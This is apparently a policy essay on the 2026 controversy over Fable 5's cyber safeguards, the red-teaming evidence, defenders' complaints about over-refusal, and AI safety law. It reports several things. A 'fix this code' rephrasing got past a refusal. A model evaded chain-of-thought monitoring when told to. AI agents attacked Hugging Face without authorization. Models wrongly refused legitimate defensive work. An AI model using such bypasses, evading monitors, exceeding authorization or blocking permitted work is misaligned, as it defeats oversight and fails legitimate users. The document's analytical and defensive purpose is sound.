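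Anthropic places finding vulnerabilities in two of the categories, high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find the flaw and low-risk if they could. A classifier cannot easily apply this distinction, because a request to check a program for flaws looks the same whether the program contains an obvious mistake or one that only a top expert would spot. The difference may not appear until the model has found something. A wide safety margin is one way to deal with this uncertainty, but it blocks many ordinary checks.

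Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. A wide margin also limits what a weak jailbreak achieves, because a user who slips just past the classifier gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic counted every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, among these weak ones.

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most of its customers are not security professionals, so this average is a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for someone who looks for security flaws all day. According to the system card, Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve precision afterwards. Launching sooner therefore meant blocking some work that more precise safeguards could have safely allowed.

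The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 is automatic in Anthropic's own apps. Developers using the standard API get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic ran Fable 5 with its classifiers on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser-engine flaws into working exploits. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

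Because the classifiers fired so consistently in its capability tests, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. But the company's cyber evaluations at launch did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, so they cover only users who do not try to hide what they are doing. Whether the conclusion also holds for a determined attacker has to be judged from the red-teaming.

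### What the red-teaming found before launch

Anthropic gave its red-teamers a set of offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or taking over a target system. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the ability.

In one internal test, an AI attacker built from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without refusing had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a task. It could go back and try again whenever the classifiers blocked it, and could split the task into smaller pieces. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8, and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic does not regard the 5% figure as a sign of serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had harmless uses, including one that amounted to encrypting files on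 a remote server. The results are good evidence of improvement over earlier models, but because the task set was easy, they cannot show how well the safeguards would work against a complex attack.

The launch announcement also cited an external bug bounty, which paid people to find weaknesses and produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, the number of hours is an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts, and the participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They found two narrow jailbreaks. A separate private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, either of which would have made attacks easier. Anthropic lists these limitations in the system card, but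 someone who read only the announcement would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

Outside firms did somewhat better. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It took five days to adapt its method to the launch version of the safeguards, then spent roughly another five looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware from the model and failed. UK AISI, which tested the final safeguards on Fable 5, found a jailbreak for single questions within hours, though it could not yet reliably complete long attacks.

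These results roughly match the standard Anthropic had set itself. It expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect. This standard is unusually concrete for a developer, and an outsider can test it. But several days is a short time for a criminal group that expects to make millions, so the delay helps only if Anthropic notices the attempts while they are under way. The red-teaming measured how long the safeguards held, but not how quickly Anthropic's staff would have spotted an attacker.

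Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as universal. At launch the company had said only that outside testers had found none for long tasks in which the model acts by itself, and AISI's early result shows that the safeguards were easier to bypass for single questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the same arrangement of a general-use model with extra safeguards and a separate Mythos configuration.

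### How the companies' frameworks define "enough"

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written policies that base a model's safeguards on what it can do. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which contains its cyber thresholds. OpenAI has a single document, the *Preparedness Framework*, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the company applied it to its most capable model.

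| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cyber threshold | Tier 2: the model can carry out complete cyber operations by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay inside a system | Critical: without human help, the model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems; or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal |
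| Words for "enough" | Mitigations "necessary to keep risks low" | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| Evidence | Automated tests, uplift trials, outside red-teaming and outside assessments | Capability tests, expert assessments, threat models that take the safeguards into account, and an internal Safeguards Report |
| Who decides | The company's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |

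Neither company sets a numerical threshold for its standard. "Minimized" alone would mean reduced as far as possible, but "sufficiently" allows the company to stop earlier, and "low" is just as open to judgement. Two careful people could read the same red-teaming results and disagree about whether either standard was met.

The companies' thresholds also differ. A model that could write exploits for hardened systems but could not run an attack from start to finish would meet OpenAI's first condition for Critical without reaching Anthropic's Tier 2. A customer or regulator therefore cannot tell from the labels which company's model is more dangerous.

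Anthropic placed Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, in Tier 1. Models in this lower tier can give meaningful help with known attack techniques but still need people to complete large operations. Anthropic chose to add safeguards anyway because the model performed so strongly. The classifiers at the centre of the June dispute therefore went beyond what Tier 1 required, and Anthropic was making a judgement specific to this release when it described them at launch as "robust enough for a general release".

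### GPT-6 Astra: release at the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its highest standard in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not a release is planned. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, partly because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorization in a separate incident.

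For release, OpenAI required safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious users from doing the things that define the Critical level. The system card adds three catastrophic scenarios:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars

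OpenAI assessed whole campaigns as well as single requests and considered attackers who spread their work across several accounts or take over a trusted user's account.

This standard is much more precise than "sufficiently minimized", because a red-teamer can work out from it what to try. It also covers less than people ordinarily mean by misuse. Safeguards could in principle meet it and still let a model help someone attack a small company with outdated software, which might ruin the company without qualifying as a catastrophe.

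Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference probably overstates Astra's improvement. According to OpenAI's system card, the fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from AI attackers instructed to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

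A refusal rate per request also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. OpenAI therefore ran a second test in which AI attackers adjusted their approach after each answer, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra again did better than earlier models.

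Both tests left out the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in normal use, so the complete system should perform better than these figures suggest. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The company expected legitimate users to face more friction than it ultimately wants. Axios reported that the safeguards could interrupt even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

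One finding in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) counts against the layered approach. Some of the company's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering or acting. Astra controls these notes better than its predecessor and is less likely to write anything incriminating in them. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI treats this mainly as a problem of models acting without authorization, but a malicious user could give the same instruction. A more capable model may therefore weaken one of the layers meant to contain it, even as its refusals improve.

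OpenAI announced on 1 September that it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, and said in the same post that a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. The system card, published with the release two days later, reports new rounds of automated red-teaming that the company used to confirm its improvements. The advisory group and the leadership relied on the full Safeguards Report, which remains internal because parts of it could help attackers. That is a sensible reason to withhold the report, but outsiders cannot check whether the evidence justified the decision.

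### Objections to the developers' standard

The most obvious objection is that both companies want to sell their models, and their own employees decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Developers can answer that they bring in outsiders, publish unfavourable results, and sometimes hold products back. The record partly supports them. Anthropic reported AISI's early success against Fable 5 in the model's system card, and OpenAI delayed Astra to its own disadvantage.

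But developers, not outside testers, decide when to release a model and what counts as a failure. Anthropic released Fable 5 while AISI was still testing it and working on a stronger attack. In reply to the researcher's claim in June, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. The definition is reasonable, since a rude or mildly improper answer endangers nobody, but Anthropic applies it to complaints about its own product and has a strong interest in finding that they fall short. Independent testers could apply the same definition without that conflict of interest.

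Developers can also loosen their policies. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world may end up with the same capabilities behind worse safeguards. A policy without an absolute pledge can also still lead to restraint, as OpenAI's delays in August show. But Anthropic's pledge now applies only when it has a comfortable lead. A company is least likely to have one when competition is fiercest, which is also when it is under most pressure to release a model too early and when outsiders would most want to rely on the pledge.

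Competitors also influence the standard, because Anthropic blocks the search for a vulnerability only if other widely available models could not easily find it. Every release by another company can therefore shrink the set of requests that Fable 5 should refuse. If a rival sold an equally capable model with weak safeguards, much of what Anthropic now treats as high-risk would count as low-risk, although the vulnerabilities would be just as dangerous.

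Anthropic replies that once many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can fix it. This argument is convincing for any single flaw, since a refusal would hardly slow an attacker who can use another model. But if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. No developer can prevent this by being strict alone, and Anthropic has asked for regulation that would apply the same rules to all frontier developers.

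## The security profession's view: blocking too much also does harm

Many security professionals thought the suspension of Fable 5 had made the computer systems they protect less safe. They also objected to the way developers and officials judge safeguards. Red-teamers count how often an attacker gets through, and a model that refused every request, including a hospital's request to check its own software, would get the best possible score on that measure. The security professionals want a standard that also counts the defenders a safeguard blocks.

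### "Fix this code"

Anthropic privately gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She was the only outside expert then known to have read it, so the public debate relied heavily on her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

By her account, Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

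Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she considers help with this cycle the most valuable thing a model can do for security. She argues that nobody could meaningfully remove the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence.

Her description seems milder than Anthropic's, which says the model once wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both may be describing the same code, because testers normally check a fix by running an attack on the old version of a program, where it should succeed, and on the new version, where it should fail. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, made a similar point in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He thought the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, which can show intruders how to attack but also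 show security teams what they have to protect.

An attacker could also have the model fix someone else's code and then compare the two versions to find the flaw, as Zvi describes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a newsletter on AI. He thinks this would help very little, because the attacker would still have to write the exploit. Even so, it makes "fix this code" a dual-use request. Moussouris is more convincing on the harm of blocking the request than on whether it is purely defensive.

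What happened next supports her on the cost. Anthropic was able to block the technique, but only by interrupting more routine coding and debugging.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to treating the request as dangerous. Coding models exist partly to fix bugs, Willison (2026) wrote on his blog, and security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. He thought non-technical officials had heard for months about models that can "craft cyber attacks" and now seemed ready to ban any model that helps people secure their code.

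Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reader, which is a reason for some caution, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her, according to an extract that Willison posted. She has relevant experience, as she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and helped renegotiate an earlier set of export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on such controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it covered reporting a vulnerability to the company that could fix it and helping the victim of an attack. Moussouris and her colleagues took years to win exemptions for defensive work.

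### The open letter

On Sunday 14 June, two days after the shutdown, a group led by Stamos published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross. The letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asked them to lift the controls on both models. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including Moussouris, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie, Veracode's co-founder Chris Wysopal and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) also lists signatories from Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and Johns Hopkins University. The number of signatories later passed 100.

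According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories argued that Amazon's technique had only made Fable 5 review code for security, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that other models would do the same. They concluded that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it.

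Moussouris acknowledged that she was the only signatory who had read Amazon's report. The letter is good evidence of what defenders need from a model, since that is the signatories' field, but it cannot independently confirm how little the bypass unlocked.

Stamos's own defence of Fable 5 also has a gap. He told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. But Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so the difference lasts only as long as those safeguards hold. He added, more convincingly, that Amazon had not claimed to have got anything like that out of Fable 5.

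The signatories did not object to looking for bypasses. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos said Amazon had done nothing wrong, because a company that hosts Anthropic's models shares responsibility for their security. He worried about what other developers would conclude from the government's reaction. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), he said the reaction had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

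The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* quotes David Sacks, speaking for the administration's side, as claiming that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Even if that is true, it concerns Anthropic's conduct and doesn't address the harm to defenders, who lost the models either way.

### Why most blocks hit legitimate users

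A classifier can be very accurate and still block mostly legitimate users, because attackers are rare. The following figures are invented to show how this works.

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 cybersecurity requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others.

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
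| Legitimate | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,940 | 949,060 |

Of the 50,940 requests the classifier blocks, only 990, or about 2%, are malicious, so it blocks about 50 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

That may still be a good trade. If each mistaken block wastes $10 of somebody's time, the classifier costs about $505 for each malicious request it stops, which is cheap if even a few of those requests would have led to a serious break-in. But suppose the developer widens the safety margin with a stricter setting that catches 99.9% of malicious requests and blocks 10% of legitimate ones. It stops nine more malicious requests and blocks another 49,950 legitimate ones, so each additional malicious request stopped costs $55,500.

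The stricter setting might be worth even that much harm if the nine requests were for help with attacking a power grid, but it would not be if they were for flaws that any free scanner would find. A developer therefore needs to know what the next increase in strictness would stop and what harm it would do, and can't learn either from a high overall catch rate.

Users also differ widely around the $10 average. A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the question and lose only a minute, but a security team responding to an attack may lose much more.

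### What defenders have measured and reported

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models refused requests from real defenders. The 2,390 prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate was much higher for some kinds of work than for others.

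| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for prompts without them. Users who said they were authorized, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues tested whether this was only because people mention authorization when a request is sensitive. When they removed the authorization from the refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have made refusal more likely.

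There is good reason to give users' unverifiable claims little weight, since attackers make the same claims. But a model that treats a request as more suspicious because it includes such a claim penalizes honest users for explaining themselves.

These percentages are a poor guide to current products because the models date from 2024 and the study did not test the separate classifiers now used with models like Fable 5. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague or generic answers as refusals, so the share of outright refusals was lower than 12.2%. The study is better evidence about which tasks refusals affect most, because defenders still have to discuss attacks to stop them.

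Security professionals have made similar complaints about newer models. The day after Fable 5's release, TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* quoted Matt Suiche, a security veteran, as saying that just asking for secure code got users moved to the weaker Opus 4.8. He suspected that the safeguards were reacting to keywords. According to the open letter, Fable 5's strictness was a "source of humor" among security professionals on launch day.

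The most serious complaint came from a real emergency, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first tried using leading commercial models to analyse the traces the intruders had left. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, Anthropic's practice of passing blocked requests from Fable 5 to an Opus model may not have helped.

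The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Fortune (2026) reports that the team analysed more than 17,000 log records this way. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, so the refusals did no lasting damage in this case.

Other companies might not recover so easily. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco Talos, the network company's threat-research arm, points out that Hugging Face runs open-weight models as its business, while most security teams have neither the hardware nor the staff to do so at short notice. Cisco Talos advises companies to measure how often their models refuse security work and suggests several alternatives, such as automatically sending refused requests to a model without such restrictions. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, advises them to test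 a suitable open-weight model before they need one.

If many companies follow this advice, strict safeguards will shift much security work to models with few or no safeguards. The developers of the strict models would then see less of that work, so they would have less legitimate activity to compare with suspicious activity in their monitoring.

### The case for blocking heavily anyway

People who accept heavy blocking point out that an attacker needs to succeed only once. In the example above, ten malicious requests still get through, and one of them could be enough to cause serious harm. Zvi reports a version of this argument in which a bear leaves its cage and eats two flowers. The bear hurt nobody, but the cage still failed. He accepts the argument in general but rejects it for Fable 5, because he thinks the model did what it should have done. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken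 the model down when the White House asked, so not everyone who opposed the export controls sided with the company.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier observes that doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to blow up bridges, yet they rarely do. He believes that the long training that gives them the skill also gives them a moral code. AI can give people the ability without the training. If he is right, the number of past attackers is a poor guide to the number of future ones, and the share of malicious requests may rise.

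A developer may also have to choose between releasing a heavily restricted model and having no general release. The restricted model was probably the better choice for the many Fable 5 customers who do not work in security.

These are good reasons to block requests that could lead directly to severe harm, but weaker reasons to block routine repairs, because an attacker gains little from getting one past the classifier. The imbalance between attack and defence is also a reason to help defenders. Because a defender has to find and close as many flaws as possible, while an intruder needs only one, the defender may need the model's help far more often.

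The disagreement is partly between professions. Booth's TIME report *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (2026) describes two communities in conflict over how to keep AI under control and who should decide whether it is safe. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* found a similar split over AI agents that had acted without authorization. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure to give the models the right goals, while security practitioners saw companies that had skipped basic precautions. The essay says both sides make important points and that the polarization is counterproductive.

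The same habits of mind may have shaped the argument about misuse. Security professionals deal with flawed software every day and rank each new flaw by the damage it could do, so they see a minor bypass as routine. Someone who expects models to become far more dangerous is more likely to treat it as a warning. But the two groups overlap, as Schneier's concern about untrained attackers shows.

### Verified access as a way out

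Both sides can agree on verified access, which lets a developer serve vetted defenders separately and keep strict safeguards for everyone else. Members of Congress had asked for something similar a month before the suspension, in a letter of 13 May urging Cairncross to plan for "controlled defensive access" to the most capable models for trusted defenders (published by Rep. Latta's office, 2026).

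Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives organizations access to a Mythos model. It began in April with about 50 that manage critical infrastructure, according to The Conversation, and had grown to hundreds in 15 countries by early June, according to TechCrunch. Since June, members have needed the US government's approval as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic's 30-day record-keeping covers their traffic too. The company's plan to ease Fable 5's blocks on penetration testing and exploit development also depends on verified access.

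OpenAI's programmes include Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber, which admits verified individuals as well as teams. The company at first limited the most advanced cyber work with GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

The invented figures from before show what such a programme could do. If verified users send 80% of the legitimate requests and the classifier stops checking their requests, mistaken blocks fall from 49,950 to 9,990. But suppose ten of the 1,000 malicious requests come from verified accounts, because someone has stolen a password or an employee is dishonest. All ten get through, along with about ten of the remaining 990, so the number of malicious requests that succeed doubles to about 20.

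The ten requests from verified accounts may also be the most dangerous, because they go to a model that will do more. Developers therefore have to monitor trusted users for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a bank's account starting to scan other companies' networks. They could also unlock only what a user's work requires. For example, a team that analyses malware has no obvious need for a model that attacks industrial controls.

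An organization's account is harder to check than a person's, because many employees may share it and the developer may not know which of them is using it. According to White House officials, Anthropic took days to identify some of the organizations that already had access to Mythos. Trusted users get a model with few safeguards, so a mistake in vetting could do more damage than a narrow jailbreak of the public version.

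### Defenders who remain outside

Verified access helps only the people a developer admits. A programme for operators of critical infrastructure leaves out the volunteer who maintains a small open-source project, even if thousands of companies use it in their products. It also leaves out independent researchers, who often have no employer to vouch for them. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that vetted programmes and strict safeguards now hinder both legitimate network defenders and researchers who study attacks.

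The profession has long relied on such outsiders. Bug bounties pay people outside an organization to report flaws, and Moussouris set up the first ones at Microsoft and the Pentagon. But developers find these outsiders hard to vet, and a criminal could easily pose as one. OpenAI admits individuals, which deals with part of the problem, although proof of someone's name does not show that they have good intentions. A developer could ask for a record of responsibly reported flaws, but newcomers do not have one.

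The June order excluded people by nationality. According to reports collected by Zvi, British prime minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, and the US government refused. An administration official called exempting any other country, even a close ally, "completely illogical", and said the US was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere.

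The official had a point about Fable 5, since a bypass works equally well in London and Washington. That is a much weaker argument for withholding Mythos 5 from British organizations that Anthropic had already vetted, because their access never depended on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers bypassed. Zvi adds that the order also threatened to shut out AISI's testers.

Excluding allies can also harm Americans. Scientific American reported a warning that intruders may enter US systems through a weaker partner abroad, and that the failure of major European banks would hurt the United States. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told the magazine that the restriction was a "very blunt instrument" and that he feared it would drive customers to Chinese companies.

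Fable 5's return in July did not end the exclusion, because Anthropic's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

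## The standard in law: assess, disclose and be audited

After the June suspension, members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick what criteria he had applied. Legislators in the European Union and three US states have tried to set criteria in advance. They want known duties and outside checks to determine whether safeguards are good enough, rather than a company alone or an emergency order. Anthropic has also asked for a statutory process.

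A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework, to follow it, to reduce risk to an acceptable level, or to submit to an audit. A developer that has weak safeguards but promised nothing better has not violated its framework, so a regulator could find the safeguards inadequate only if the law required an acceptable level of risk.

### The European Union requires acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely enough to affect public safety or security, among other things. *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union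 level".

The word "mitigate" leaves open how far a company must reduce a risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to help show that they comply, goes further. Its safety and security chapter lists cyber offence among the systemic risks. A signatory has to work through these steps:

1. It identifies the risks its model poses and describes how each could lead to harm.
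2. It tests the model and estimates the risks.
3. It compares the results with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that it has specified itself.
4. It decides whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model.

Signatories also commit to safety mitigations that keep the risks acceptable, and to sending the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". At least one developer has organized its policy around the same risks. Its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) assesses whether each risk is acceptable, covering cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

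The company chooses the acceptance criteria, but the Commission can disagree with the result. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Under Article 55, a company that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and, if the evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk, call on the company to mitigate that risk. It can also have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore find safeguards inadequate even if the company had followed its own framework exactly.

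Neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure for acceptable risk. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) expects that appropriate measures will often have to be "at least the state of the art", so the minimum can rise as safeguards improve. If one developer builds a much better classifier, the others may have to match it. Under its rule for finding vulnerabilities, by contrast, Anthropic blocks less as other models become able to find the same flaws.

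The Code itself includes one such comparison. A company need not apply the Code's protections against model theft if its model is less capable than one anyone can already download.

### California makes companies keep their own promises

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against severe harms. A year later he signed SB 53, which an analysis for the California Legislature described as a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

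*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies mainly to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" several matters, including its capability thresholds, its mitigations, and its pre-release review of whether those mitigations are adequate.

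If a company breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can also sue over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. But the law doesn't specify what level of protection a company must commit to in its framework.

This gives companies a reason to promise little. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of attack by expert red-teamers. If a company promised that in its framework, the attorney general could hire experts to test whether the classifiers did. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to keep risks "sufficiently minimized", the phrase OpenAI uses. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

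### Most human hacking falls outside the state laws

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words, and the definition covers little of the misuse at issue in the Fable 5 case. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
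- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Under these laws, a model can pose a catastrophic risk by helping a person with biological weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts largely by itself. Suppose a criminal gets a model to write an exploit, then uses it to break into a chain of hospitals and does $2 billion in damage. On the natural reading, the laws do not count this as a catastrophic risk, because a human directed the attack. If the criminal instead gave an AI agent a list of hospitals and left it to work alone, the attack would probably count. The laws do not define how much human direction is "meaningful".

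The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend its model's answer by pointing to a textbook or a public database of exploits, but not to a rival's model. This baseline is stricter than Anthropic's, which takes other widely available models into account.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap, because it does not cover a bypass that friendly researchers find and disclose. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve actual harm, such as deaths after someone steals a model's weights, though a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count. SB 53 was already in force in June, but Anthropic would not have had to report Amazon's finding, as publicly described, to California.

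### New York dropped its bar on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature first passed a stronger law. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required safeguards against "unreasonable risks of critical harm". It also barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk, a prohibition that Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* also describes. Under that prohibition, the attorney general could have challenged weak safeguards regardless of what the company's own framework promised.

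The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one that has no bar on unreasonable risk. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal copied almost word for word from SB 53, and that legislators then won back a few stronger provisions.

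The new version of New York's law is still slightly stricter than California's. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter in its framework, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also have a current disclosure statement to deploy a frontier model in New York. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing one doesn't show that the model has any safeguards.

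Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* raised the serious objection that the original bar gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. A developer might have learned only from a lawsuit that its safeguards fell short. Members of Congress made much the same complaint about Lutnick's order.

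The two cases differ in procedure, however. An attorney general who wants a penalty has to produce evidence and persuade a court, and the company can respond, whereas Lutnick's order took effect the evening it arrived. New York could also have kept the bar and told an agency to define "unreasonable" more precisely. Without the bar, the state can do little about a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework.

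### Illinois adds a compulsory auditor

Illinois became the third state to adopt this kind of law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its law uses the same template as the other two. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is also the first to require independent audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill had originally included third-party audits and that California's expert working group had recommended them, but neither state's final law required them.

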